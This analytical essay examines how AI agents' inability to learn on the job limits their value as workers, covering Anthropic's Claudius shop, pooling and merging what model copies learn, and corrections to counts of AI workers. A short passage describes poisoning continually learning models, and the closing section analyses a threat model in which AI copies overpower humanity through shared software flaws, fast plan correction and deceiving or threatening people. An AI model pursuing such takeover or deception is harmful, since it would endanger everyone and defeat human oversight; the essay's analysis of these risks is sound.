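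Claudius lost money. Employees talked it into giving discounts and into selling tungsten cubes, some for less than they cost. When one employee pointed out that nearly all its customers worked at Anthropic, so a discount for Anthropic staff made little sense, Claudius agreed and announced it would end its discount codes. Within days it was offering them again, whereas a human shopkeeper who also gave in to customers would usually remember having decided to stop.

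In the second phase the shop did much better. Anthropic reports that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. Several things had changed:

- Newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, replaced Sonnet 3.7.
- Claudius got software for keeping customer records, and it could see what each item had cost.
- It had to check prices and delivery times before it made an offer.
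- A second agent acted as its manager, and a third designed merchandise.

People made these changes. When Claudius sold at a loss, Anthropic's staff noticed and put the cost where the agent would see it. Anthropic wrote that "we continued to iterate on the architecture throughout". The Decoder attributes the profits to new models, software improvements and more bureaucracy. In the update rule given earlier, U turns experience into a changed system, and here people outside the system did most of that. The customer records are a kind of memory store, and Claudius may have used them to learn about its regulars, but nobody tested this by running the shop with the records wiped.

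The project suggests that an agent that doesn't reliably learn from its own mistakes can still run a profitable small business, because written procedures can substitute for experience. But people had to write those procedures, and a firm that counts Claudius as one worker should also count the hours they spent repeatedly redesigning its job. The models also improved over the same period, so it is impossible to tell how much of the profit came from better models and how much from the redesign.

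The Decoder reports that Claudius was still open to manipulation and made legal errors. For example, it offered someone a security job at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. The model surely knew from training that minimum wages exist, so it failed to apply what it knew. The models are more than a year old, and newer ones might need fewer rules.

### What the successful tasks have in common

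Agents seem to succeed more often when a task depends little on the rest of the workplace, when what the agent needs to know is written down where it can read it, and when the result can be checked quickly and accurately. The ratings below are rough, and METR, OpenAI and Epoch AI did not classify the tasks this way.

| Task | Result | Self-contained | Written down | Checkable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
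| METR's long software tasks | Half succeed at up to 27 hours | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Monitoring training runs at OpenAI | 79% succeed | Partly | Mostly | Yes |
| Inference code at OpenAI | 25% succeed | No | Partly | Mostly |
| Graphics in Epoch AI's style | Below standard | Yes | Yes, as examples | Only by eye |
| Scoring philosophical arguments | Worse than people | Yes | Yes | No |
| New evaluations for METR | None useful | No | Partly | No |

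The graphics and philosophical arguments tasks fit Patel's argument poorly, because agents did badly on both despite having nearly everything they needed. Neither task had a reliable way to check the work. Reinforcement learning needs scores, so models start out less able in fields where scoring is hard. An agent also can't correct itself on the job if it can't tell a good answer from a bad one. A programmer's agent can run the tests and try again ten times in an hour, which makes up for a good deal of missing experience.

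Agents usually failed at inference code, and this is the best evidence that they are limited by missing experience, because engineers can test whether such code works and how fast it runs. The 2025 developers' complaint about backwards compatibility fits this pattern. In both cases, the difficulty may lie in facts about one system that its maintainers know but haven't written down.

Most jobs include both tasks with checkable results and tasks that require context and judgement. An accountant, for example, reconciles bank statements and decides whether a client's explanation for a late payment is plausible. An agent can reconcile the statements without knowing the client, and can check the result to the cent. To assess the explanation, it would need to know the client's history and have better judgement than current models show even when they have all the facts.

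## Would copies that share what they learn remove the limit?

A developer whose model runs as a million instances could in principle train it on what all of them learn, while a human bookkeeper learns from only one career. If this worked, learning on the job might change from a weakness of AI to its greatest advantage over people. Several of the researchers who take the weakness most seriously expect this to happen.

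### The case for a reversal

In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Geoffrey Hinton (2023), who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, argues that digital models can share what they learn more easily than people can. A person's knowledge depends on their particular brain and dies with it. Other people can acquire that knowledge only by imitating what the person says and does, which makes education "a slow and painful process". A digital model's weights run equally well on any suitable hardware, so thousands of identical copies can each process different data, compute changes to their weights, and average those changes. Every copy then benefits from all the data.

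In a 2025 lecture, Hinton said that digital copies are millions of times more efficient than people at sharing information, according to a summary on the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page. He later said on a podcast that copies with a trillion connections would exchange around a trillion bits, as quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*.

A trillion bits is 125 gigabytes, or roughly 125,000 books of plain text. Copies can send each other that much, but they may have learned far less. If a copy spent its day on ten invoices and received one correction, its trillion-bit update contains little beyond those invoices and that correction. Hinton also says weight-sharing is why chatbots know so much more than any one person, so his argument describes how developers already train models. Deployed instances don't share this way, because their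 weights stay fixed.

Patel thinks copies that share what they learn will eventually remove the limit. In his June 2025 essay, he predicted a sudden jump in AI's value once models can learn on the job, because copies doing different jobs could combine what they learned. He thought that such an AI, in effect learning every job in the world, might become superintelligent quite quickly without any further advance in algorithms. This prediction fits his pessimism about current models, because the more a worker's value depends on experience, the more a million careers' worth of experience should add.

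In December, Patel passed on a more specific suggestion from the AI researcher Beren Millidge. Agents would do jobs and learn from them separately, then send what they learned back to a "hive mind" model, which would distil it in batches. Each agent could be quite specialised, with a general reasoning core and the knowledge its own job requires.

### Sharing notes

Instances can pool what they learn most easily by reading each other's notes, which requires no training. *Revolutionizing Long-Term Memory in AI* (2026) compares a single agent that kept notes with ten agents that shared theirs. The ten reached a success rate of 0.62 after 50 questions each, and the single agent needed 500 questions to do as well. On this test, other agents' experience was about as useful as an agent's own. But the agents took their questions in different shuffled orders, so some of the benefit may have come from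 looking up how another agent had handled the same question.

Notes written by one kind of system can also help another kind. In *EpiCon* (2026), agents used a bank of experience that another system had built. Across eleven benchmarks, their scores rose by an average of 3.2 points when the two systems used different models, and by 4.2 when they used different harnesses. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) reports that coding agents did better as the shared pool grew, and did best when the pool drew on all nine domains tested.

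These tests involve little that is true of only one user. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, looked at that problem directly. Their system shares procedures between users but keeps each user's preferences private. A shared procedure can remind the agent to check a preference, such as how this user likes code to be named, and the agent then looks up the answer in that user's own memory. Averaged over four models, the scores were:

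| Test | No memory | User's preferences | Plus user's own past experience | Plus other users' experience | Plus other users' preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using websites | 36.0 | – | 43.3 | 46.5 | – |
| Delivery, in-store and travel services | 7.1 | 22.0 | 22.4 | 24.2 | 22.8 |
| Coding over many sessions | 1.9 | 64.6 | 67.3 | 68.6 | 64.4 |

Other users' experience helped in all three tests, by 1.4 to 3.2 points. On the service tasks, knowing the user's own preferences added 15 points, about eight times as much as other users' experience did. Adding other users' preferences made the average worse in both tests that included them. The website test favours sharing because Hu and colleagues left the tested site out of the user's own history, and sharing helps most when users have little experience of their own.

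### Averaging and merging weights

Copies can share through notes only what somebody wrote down. To share anything else, a developer has to combine changes to the weights. The most direct way is to train one model on everyone's sessions, as Cursor does. *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* considers a version in which Anthropic would train a new model each month on successful Claude Code sessions. This might produce very powerful coding agents, but according to the essay's title, it would not be continual learning. A lesson learned on Monday would reach an employer's office a month later, if at all, mixed with everyone else's.

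Federated learning leaves the sessions where they are. A server sends the current weights θ to k copies. Each copy trains on its own data and sends back only the change it made, vᵢ. The server applies the average,

θ_new = θ + (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₖ) / k

and sends out the new weights for another round. If every copy takes one small training step on the same amount of data, the average is the same as one step on all the data together. Keeping the data apart then costs nothing, which is the situation Hinton describes. But sending a trillion numbers back and forth after every step is slow, so the copies usually train for longer between rounds. They then drift apart, and the average no longer equals training on everything.

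The tiny model of payment times from earlier shows how averaging what copies learn can go wrong. Suppose one copy works where public bodies pay in 60 days and learns *a* = 60, while another works where they pay in 20 and learns *a* = 20. The average, *a* = 40, is wrong in both places. Averaging also dilutes rare lessons. If one copy in a thousand learns the correction for small invoices, *c* = −10, and the others leave *c* at zero, the average is −0.01. Adding the changes together would preserve the full correction, but it would multiply by a thousand any lesson that all the copies had learned.

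Model merging takes this to an extreme. The copies train separately from start to finish, and someone combines them once. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, made 10,866 merged models from specialists in nine fields, covering mathematics, science and programming. The average error after merging k specialists closely followed

L(k) = L∞ + A / (k + b)

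where L∞ is a floor that more specialists cannot lower, A sets how far above it the error starts, and b is a small correction. If b is zero, merging five specialists removes 80% of the gap between one specialist and the floor, and merging nine removes 89%. Wang and colleagues found that most of the improvement had come by five or six. Larger models had a lower floor and needed fewer specialists to get near it.

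In the paper's derivation, the floor depends only on the specialists' average change. As k grows, what is peculiar to one specialist fades and what they all share remains. Averaging would therefore preserve general bookkeeping knowledge but lose the port authority's invoice rule.

Conflicts between specialists can also get worse as each one learns more. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) compares image models trained briefly with ones trained eight times as long. The longer-trained models were more accurate on their own tasks (90.0% against 88.4%), but merging them with three standard methods produced models about 3% less accurate than merging the briefly trained ones. If agents at work behave the same way, the most experienced ones could be the hardest to combine.

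*Learning Not To Interfere* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to adapt five specialists before merging them so that their changes clash less. The best merged models then averaged 102.9% and 104.6% of each specialist's score in its own field. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* discusses evidence that a network which seems to have forgotten a task often needs only its last layers retrained to recover it, so conflicts of this kind may not be fundamental. But the essay also describes the opposite problem, loss of plasticity, in which earlier learning makes a network worse at learning anything new. A central model that learned from every copy for years might develop this problem.

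### Distilling many specialists into one

Something close to Millidge's hive mind already exists inside AI companies. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) explains that many developers now avoid forgetting by training a separate copy of a model for each field, such as mathematics, programming or agentic tasks, and then distilling the copies into one student. The copies are usually the same size as the student, so they are useful teachers only because they are specialised.

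The student attempts a task, and the specialist for that field grades every token of the attempt. In the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, the main part of the grade for token yₜ is

log [ π_teacher(yₜ) / π_student(yₜ) ]

If the student gave the token a 10% chance and the teacher would have given it 40%, the ratio is 4 and its logarithm, the grade, is positive, so training makes the token more likely. The grade is negative if the teacher would have given the token a lower chance than the student did. The finished student matched or beat the strongest teacher in most fields. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes combining twelve specialists in the same way.

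Some of what the teachers learned can be lost in distillation. In *No Pain, More Gain* (2026), a student came close to its teacher in finance but lagged in medicine and tool use, although merging the teachers' weights before distillation helped a good deal. *Train4Merge* (2026) measures what share of the teachers' improvement a student recovers. The share was 138% when the teachers were trained by reinforcement learning, meaning that the student improved more than they had, but 85% when they were trained to copy example answers. This is a problem for Millidge's idea, because offices can often supply a corrected example but seldom the scores that reinforcement learning needs.

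More elaborate distillation may not be necessary, since *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a finding that merging the weights alone recovers most of the gains. *P$^2$-MOPD* (2026) combines the two approaches by training the student and the mixture of specialists together.

A hive mind built from agents at work would be much harder to make. The developers of these models chose a dozen or so fields, built scored practice for each, and knew which specialist to use for each task. An accounting firm's agent and a shipping firm's agent may both have learned to prepare invoices, but in incompatible ways, and a new task wouldn't come with a label showing which method to use. Size is also a problem, because the Solar teachers had 250 billion weights each and the system could therefore keep only one on its chips at a time. At one byte per weight, a thousand such teachers would take up 250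 terabytes, though adapters would need much less.

Millidge himself sees a difficulty in changing a model that has long-term memories. According to a summary by Baseten (2026), a company that runs AI models for other firms, he argues that memories mostly work as pointers to patterns in the network and don't contain the information themselves. If further training changes the patterns, the pointers may no longer lead to the right place. An agent's private adapter could have a similar problem whenever the hive mind updates the weights underneath it, but notes in plain English don't.

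### What a million tasks elsewhere are worth

How much pooling helps depends on how much of the work is local. Suppose half the cost of a task comes from its general difficulty and half from things peculiar to the workplace, and that each half falls with practice along the customs clerk's learning curve. For a worker on their Gth general task and Lth local one, the cost as a share of the starting cost is

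½·G^(−0.32) + ½·L^(−0.32)

| Worker | General tasks | Local tasks | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete beginner | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Experienced person, new to the firm | 1,000 | 1 | 55% |
| Pooled instance, new to the firm | 1,000,000 | 1 | 51% |
| Pooled instance with some local practice | 1,000,000 | 10 | 25% |
| Veteran of the firm | 1,000 | 1,000 | 11% |
| Pooled instance with more local practice | 1,000,000 | 140 | 11% |

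The pooled instance has a thousand times as much general experience as the person who has just joined, but it is only about five percentage points cheaper. Doing ten local tasks then lowers its cost by about 26 points. If it forgets its local work every night, its cost stays at 51%, however many millions of tasks other instances do elsewhere. Baseten makes the related point that employees may hear an instruction once and have to follow it from then on. Pooling cannot supply that instruction, because nobody at any other firm heard it.

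In the same example, however, an instance that keeps its local lessons catches up with the veteran after about 140 local tasks, because its general skill is much better. Fourteen instances at the same firm could split those tasks, doing ten each and sharing their notes, perhaps in a single day. So although pooling between firms can't replace local experience, pooling within a firm can shorten the time it takes to get it.

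The even split between general and local is an assumption, and the result is sensitive to it. If 90% of the cost were general, the pooled instance would match the veteran on its first day at the firm. Some of the American wage studies found that experience in an industry matters much more than experience with one employer, which would favour the pooled instance. The formula also counts other instances' tasks as equal to an instance's own, but Hu and colleagues found that other users' experience added less.

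### Will clients allow it?

A hospital or law firm may not be allowed to let its sessions train a model that others use. Even where the law permits it, a company may not want to. An engineering firm that has spent twenty years learning how to win contracts from ports has no reason to teach that to its rivals' agents.

In his August 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel expects AI companies to push hard for this data. They may offer discounts to customers who allow training on their sessions, especially for difficult and valuable work, much as Google gives away search. They may also withhold their best models from customers who refuse. Small firms with little to hide would probably take the discount, and the pooled data would then best cover the kinds of work that matter least to competition.

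Federated learning helps with confidentiality because the records never leave the client. It helps the engineering firm less, because the averaged update is meant to make other copies better at what the firm's copy learned. The update can also reveal something about the data behind it. Copies could instead share only general procedures. Hu and colleagues built a system that prompts the model to replace details from one user with blanks before it shares a lesson, but they tested whether this improves the work, not whether it protects confidential information.

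### Errors that spread

A bookkeeper who misunderstands the port's rule makes one firm's invoices late, but the same mistake in a memory that a thousand instances read could make invoices late at every firm they work for. *Memory Transfer Learning* found that shared memories did harm mainly when they came from an unsuitable domain and misled the agent, when they gave false signs that the work was correct, or when the agent applied a procedure where it did not fit.

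Someone could also plant harmful material on purpose. Patel asks how a developer would stop users from slipping hidden malicious behaviour into a model that learns from all of them. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a 2026 essay, suggests that goals and values could also spread between instances through shared memories or training. Safety training currently has the advantage of coming last, because the weights don't change after release. A model that keeps learning would lose that advantage.

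Developers can limit the damage from bad lessons. They can hold new lessons for review, record where each came from, accept only those supported by several unrelated users' work, and test every new version before release. If instances share lessons through notes, the speed of sharing also helps correct mistakes, because deleting one bad entry corrects every instance immediately. An employer can't do that with a mistaken belief held by a thousand employees. If the lessons have been merged into the model itself, there is no entry to delete, so the developer may have to return to an earlier version and lose the good lessons learned since.

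These checks can also reject correct lessons, though. A rule that only one client in the country applies looks much like a mistake, and a filter that requires several independent confirmations will reject both. Pooling is therefore safest for common lessons, which a well-trained model is also most likely to have learned already.

### Some lessons take years to arrive

A thousand copies working for one day do as much work as one copy working for a thousand days, but they don't see the consequences of their work that take longer than a day to appear. A programmer's shortcut may cause no trouble until the system has ten times as many users. A client who felt rushed in March may leave the following January. A worker who stays learns to connect these outcomes to their causes, but extra copies working in March can't learn why the client left, because it hasn't happened yet.

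A model could avoid many of these delays by studying years of company records of past decisions and their results before it starts work. Once a group of instances has been working for a while, it also gets results every day, some from decisions made last week and others from decisions made last year, so the long wait happens only once for each new kind of decision.

Pooling also makes slow lessons easier to recognise. Suppose 10% of an accountant's clients leave each year, and presenting the bill a certain way raises this to 12%. With 50 clients, that means one extra client leaves each year, which nobody could distinguish from bad luck. Detecting the difference with reasonable confidence takes about 3,800 clients billed each way. A pool of instances could have that many in one year, whereas a person would not reach that number in a career. The pool would still have to wait the year to see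 which clients left, and if the tax rules or the software changed in the meantime, the lesson might already be out of date.

A model that pools what its copies learn should be better than people at finding weak patterns in ordinary work, but no faster at learning the results of a new strategy. The people who check its work would also have to wait for those results. An instance that seemed to master a job in a week might have learned only the part that gives feedback within a week.

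### Would the first developer to pool well stay ahead?

Patel's two later essays differ on whether the first company with AI that learns on the job would gain a runaway lead. In December 2025, he expected that it would not. The first such system would probably learn only moderately well, and rivals would be able to see roughly how it worked and copy it. Earlier supposed advantages, such as having more chat users, had done little to reduce competition, and the leading companies kept overtaking each other.

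He also expected diminishing returns. The first thousand AI consultants would each learn a great deal, the next thousand less, and he doubted that the millionth would see anything very important that the others had missed. He suspected the benefit would follow a power law in the number of instances. The small studies so far are consistent with this. Merging specialists brings most of its benefit by the time six have been merged, and in *Continual-ARC* a second user's puzzles helped more than a third's and fourth's.

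Rare events are the main exception. A bookkeeper who handles ten invoices a day would see a type of fraud that occurs once in 100,000 invoices about once every 40 years. A million instances working at that pace would see it 100 times a day. In fraud detection, medicine or research, where unusual cases can matter more than all the others, very large numbers of instances might remain useful for much longer than in consulting.

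By August 2026, Patel was predicting that the returns to being ahead would accelerate. The best model would attract more users with harder work, and their feedback would improve it, which would attract still more users. A company that kept its best model to itself for four months would lose four months of this learning, so he expected pressure to release models sooner. He also thought that on-the-job learning would give the leading companies the lasting protection from competitors that they lack today.

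That protection comes mainly from switching costs. Today a programmer can start a project with OpenAI's Codex and finish it with Claude Code. Once a model has been learning a company's work for months, changing provider would be like dismissing an experienced employee and training a replacement, so the provider could charge much more.

These effects have different sources and could differ greatly in size, as the earlier example shows. Suppose the leading developer has pooled a million general tasks and its rival only 100,000. For a client new to both, the cost is 50.6% with the leader and 51.3% with the rival, which gives it little reason to prefer either. For a client whose instances have done a thousand local tasks with the leader, the cost is about 6% there but would be 51% for the first task with the rival, more than eight times as much. On these numbers, Patel was right to say in December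 that pooled learning would not create a runaway lead and in August that customers could become hard to win away. The second effect does not require pooling between firms.

The strength of the lock-in will depend on where the learning is stored. An adapter works only with the model it was trained on, so a customer that leaves has to abandon it. A customer can take its notes to another provider, and the *EpiCon* results suggest that a different model can make some use of them. Customers will lose a lot by switching if Patel is right that notes are a poor substitute for learning in the weights, and much less if notes turn out to be nearly as good. A customer that keeps its own session records could also use them to train a competitor's model, and a competitor that wanted the business might pay for the training.

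## How should missing experience change a count of AI instances as workers?

Most counts of AI workers divide the available computing power by the amount one instance uses, and treat each instance as a full worker. Correcting such a count for missing experience requires estimating how much a capable newcomer produces compared with someone who has been in the job for years.

### A discount for missing experience

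Suppose a veteran spends a share *w* of their working time on tasks that need local knowledge, and a newcomer takes *m* times as long over those tasks but is just as fast at everything else. Work that takes the veteran one hour then takes the newcomer (1 − w) + w·m hours. The newcomer's output, as a share of the veteran's, is

1 / ((1 − w) + w·m)

An experienced programmer's 40-hour week might include 20 hours of work that depends on knowing the system. If a newcomer takes 5 times as long on that work (m = 5), they need 100 hours for it and 20 for the rest, or 120 hours in total. The newcomer therefore produces a third as much per week, and a million such newcomers produce as much as about 333,000 veterans. If m is 18, they produce as much as about 105,000.

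These figures are only illustrative. The 5 and 18 come from METR's comparison of maintainers with contractors on four short tasks in one repository, and the half is a guess.

Rearranging the formula gives 1 / (1 + w(m − 1)), so only the product w(m − 1) matters. This is the extra time a newcomer needs for each hour of a veteran's work, and an employer can measure it without deciding which tasks are local. In Brynjolfsson's study, new support agents resolved 1.8 issues an hour and experienced ones 2.5, so the extra time was about 0.39 hours. The discount is much smaller there, and it also vanishes almost entirely if unfamiliarity costs a fixed 80 minutes per task and the tasks are long:

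| Job | w | m | Veterans equal to a million newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half local, short tasks, high ratio | 0.5 | 18 | 105,000 |
| Half local, short tasks, low ratio | 0.5 | 5 | 333,000 |
| Customer support | – | – | 720,000 |
| Half local, eight-hour tasks with 80 extra minutes each | 0.5 | 1.17 | 923,000 |

An AI instance may also need a different m from a human contractor, because it reads faster but starts every session from scratch unless it has notes.

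### Longer hours and faster thinking

The formula compares output per hour, and an instance can work all 168 hours of the week. That is 4.2 times a 40-hour week, which more than offsets a threefold discount but does not offset a 9.5-fold one.

Li and Bye estimated how many agents the AI chips produced from 2025 through 2027 could run, based on projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits AI chip production. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* puts the result at 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at once. Running nonstop, they would work as many hours a week as about 140 to 700 million full-time employees. Dividing by three to account for missing experience gives the equivalent of 47 to 233 million experienced employees, and dividing by 9.5 gives 15 to 74 million. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers, so the size of the discount can determine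 whether the agents are equivalent to more workers than that.

The same hardware could supply the hours of about 8 billion full-time workers, about one for every person alive, if it ran a model that needed less compute. A shortage of hours is therefore unlikely to limit these agents' value. Li and Bye say that they compare only hours and that the quality of agents' work varies.

Instances can also think faster than people. *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, projects that the leading developer will run about 300,000 copies in 2027 at around 20 times human thinking speed. At that speed, even an instance with a 9.5-fold discount for missing experience would do twice as much per hour as a veteran. The developer could also run fewer copies at a higher speed. On 1,000 of the chips projected for 2027, it could run 440,000 copies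 at 45 tokens per second or 1,000 copies at 1,350. The second option makes each copy 30 times faster but cuts total output by 93%.

Greater speed shortens only the work that an instance does itself. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes millions of instances working at 10 to 100 times human speed, but adds that the physical world and other software may respond too slowly for them. Instances may also have to wait for people. *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026) reports Anthropic's study of its own workforce, in which agents spent 80% of an interactive session idle, waiting for a person to answer. If the waiting time stays the same, doubling the agent's speed shortens the session by only 10%, and no increase in speed can shorten it by more than 20%. An agent that lacks local knowledge has more to ask about, so it probably waits more.

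Growth in the number of instances can also make up for a fixed discount. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. At the 4.6-fold rate, new instances would make up for a threefold discount in less than nine months and a 9.5-fold discount in about a year and a half.

### When more copies do not help

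Missing experience can limit how good an AI instance's work gets as well as slow it down, and when it limits quality, extra copies may add nothing. The reasoning above accounts only for the slowdown.

If 20 instances each have an independent 10% chance of solving a problem, and someone can recognise the right answer, there is an 88% chance that at least one succeeds. But instances with the same weights and the same notes tend to lack the same facts. If the port authority changes its invoice rule and no instance finds out, every invoice will repeat the same mistake. The graphic design task that Hong and colleagues set is less clear-cut. A thousand attempts might include one clean graph in Epoch AI's style, but someone with the staff designer's judgment would have to pick it out.

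In research, running more instances also uses computing power that could go to experiments. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that, because experiments are the bottleneck in AI research, a company should run zero copies of an AI researcher whose ideas are no better than the best human researcher's. This goes too far, because an instance with mediocre ideas can still catch a bug that would waste an expensive experiment. The argument is more convincing for instances that only propose experiments. Researchers learn to judge which experiments are worth running largely from years of seeing how earlier ones turned out.

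Even good workers may be hard to coordinate in large numbers. In a July 2026 report summarised by Epoch AI, Phil Trammell argues that progress may be limited by how well millions of virtual researchers can divide up their work and combine the results.

Instances are worth more when they work with people who have local knowledge. With w at 0.5, a veteran who hands the general half of the job to an instance can spend the whole week on the local half. Together they do the work of two veterans, so the instance counts as a full worker even without local knowledge. A second instance would have to do its own local work, and with m at 5 it adds only a third of a veteran's output. These figures assume that the two halves of the job can be fully separated and that handing work over takes no time.

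In practice, handing work over takes time. 80,000 Hours estimates in *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* that if models could match a mid-level engineer, existing data centres could produce the output of millions of engineers. Probably fewer than 10,000 people do frontier AI research, so 80,000 Hours compares this to giving each of them 100 assistants. If each assistant needed five minutes of explanation a day, a researcher would spend more than eight hours a day on it.

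### Frozen instances, notes and pooled updates

How long the discount lasts depends on what the instances keep. For frozen instances without notes, m stays the same however long they work. Notes remove some share *c* of the extra time, which reduces m to 1 + (1 − c)(m − 1). If instances pool updates to their weights, they may also become faster than any veteran at the general part of the work. With w at 0.5, a million instances then equal this many veterans:

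| Case | m starts at 5 | m starts at 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen, no notes | 333,000 | 105,000 |
| Notes remove a quarter of the extra time | 400,000 | 136,000 |
| Notes remove three quarters of it | 667,000 | 320,000 |
| Pooling makes general work four times as fast, local work unchanged | 381,000 | 110,000 |
| Pooling removes all the extra time | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Pooling does both | 1,600,000 | 1,600,000 |

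The range for notes is a guess based loosely on *Continual-ARC*, where GLM's notes saved 12% on familiar puzzles, or 74% with expert guidance. Many firms could move up this range without a better model. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that only 26.6% of OpenAI Codex users used skill files.

How the instances are spread across employers also matters. A million instances can share their notes if they all work at one government department, but if each works at a different small firm, there are a million sets of procedures to learn.

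Pooling experience across instances could remove the discount, because each instance would start with what the others had learned. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives the example of 1,000 people in each job recording their screens and wearing head cameras. AI would then have 300 years of experience of each job within four months. A model that learned from these recordings as well as a person learns on the job would have far more experience than any veteran, so the discount could turn into a premium.

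Forethought does not expect current training methods to learn that well. It expects AI to find much more efficient methods once AI research is automated, and then to automate most work in competitive industries within about a year. It thinks skills specific to one role would take longer, because the AI would have to shadow the one person who does the job. This delay matters because even if pooling makes general work four times as fast, there is a premium only if m also falls below 1.75. Each instance would have to keep its local lessons, and customers may not allow the pooling.

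The premium could be largest in new fields, where there are no veterans. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), also from Forethought, suggests that AI systems could spend the equivalent of a million years learning an area of mathematics that was only five years old. Mathematics suits this kind of practice because a model can check a proof without waiting for real-world results. It would have much less to practise on when learning about a new law or a new type of customer.

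### How published estimates treat experience

The discount for missing experience applies only to estimates based on inputs, such as hours, tokens or running copies. An estimate based on output already reflects whatever the instances lack, so discounting it would count the same weakness twice.

Epoch AI's figure of 7 million digital workers is of the first kind, with no term for experience. It rests partly on tasks that METR timed with skilled outsiders, so on those tasks a "digital worker" is equivalent to a newcomer. Epoch AI does say that millions of instances could pick up missing skills very quickly if they learned from their work and shared what they learned. But experience is not the main uncertainty in the figure, because the 90% interval spans a factor of 750, while the illustrative discounts for missing experience are factors of 3 and 9.5.

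Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* forecasts that by early 2027 AI systems will succeed more often than not at tasks that would take a skilled engineer at an AI company a full working day. It is unusually explicit that this engineer doesn't have much context on the task. Someone who had worked on the same code for years might finish the task in half a day.

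*AI 2027*'s forecast of 300,000 copies, rising to 600,000 by the end of 2027, includes no discount for missing experience either. The developer in its scenario continuously trains new versions of its largest model, so the copies would regularly get new lessons in their weights. The forecast also depends very little on the number of copies. While that number doubles, the projected speed-up of AI research rises from 4-fold to 2,000-fold, and nearly all of that increase must come from better and faster models. The dates were always uncertain. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) explained in a note added in November 2025 that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI and that their median estimates were later.

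Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* measures AI research effort by the number of remote human researchers it would take to make the same contribution. It estimates that the "AI population" at a given level of ability could grow about 25-fold a year, with 10-fold gains in efficiency and 2.5-fold growth in computing power. AI might reach parity with human researchers on this measure while still learning poorly, by making up for it with numbers, speed and knowledge.

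Forethought calls this possibility the "paradigm tax". Current models understand today's AI methods well because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about them. When AI systems invent a new method, no such material exists. Because they need so many examples to learn, they may understand their own invention less well than human researchers would. They could write the examples themselves, but that would take time and computing power.

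Forethought argues that this would slow progress, but that progress would still accelerate. Suppose AI would have taken four months to get from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. With the tax, those steps might take six months and a month and a half, so the second would still be much faster than the first. The example assumes that the tax lengthens each step by the same proportion, but the tax could instead grow as AI moves further from anything people have written about. One reader commented that good judgement about research at a moving frontier has to come from few examples, so progress may not accelerate much until AI learns about as efficiently as people do. Forethought would presumably reply that AI companies can work on learning efficiency directly and have a strong incentive to do so.

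### Could AI still overpower humanity by numbers and speed?

Karnofsky argues in a Cold Takes essay that human-level AI could defeat humanity, meaning that it could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone if something directed it to that goal. He leaves aside whether AI would ever try. His argument starts from a count of several hundred million copies. If missing experience only makes the copies slower, the argument still holds, because dividing that count by 9.5 would leave more than ten times as many copies as the US armed forces have personnel.

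Missing experience would matter more if it made the copies' work worse, and there are good reasons to think it would. Nobody has done anything like this, so there are no records to train on. People would respond by disconnecting machines, changing procedures and moving what they wanted to protect, so a lesson from the first week might be wrong by the third. Agents in *Continual Learning Bench* often formed a wrong belief early and kept it despite feedback. Much of the knowledge the copies needed would also be local, such as how one grid operator restarts its network after a failure, or whom a particular army unit would believe. They would also have few chances to practise. If a plan has 20 steps that all have to work, and each has a 90% chance, the plan works only 12% of the time.

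The defenders would have an advantage in experience too. They could pair AI instances with people who know the systems under attack, and an instance in such a pair can count as a full worker. Instances acting against everyone would have to do the local work themselves, unless they could hire people to do it, or deceive or threaten them into it.

However, such an effort might not need much local knowledge. Thousands of organisations run the same operating systems and network equipment, so an attacker who knows of a flaw in one of these could use it against many targets. An instance that had broken into an organisation could read its manuals and messages in a few hours. Plans can be written down, and armies already rely on written procedures because their people change posts so often. If the first attempt failed, every copy could have a corrected plan within minutes. An attacker may also need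 to succeed against only one of many targets, in which case having many instances helps a great deal, provided that their attempts don't all fail for the same reason.

The best recent models also improve with practice almost as much as people do, at least in Epoch AI's board game. Long contexts and notes might provide all the learning needed for a campaign lasting a few weeks. A campaign that had to adapt for years to a resisting population would be much harder for instances with frozen weights.

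Karnofsky's copies could do anything a person can do at a computer, including AI research, so hundreds of millions of them could also work on the learning problem first. If they solved it before anyone noticed what they were planning, people could no longer rely on the discount for missing experience to protect them.
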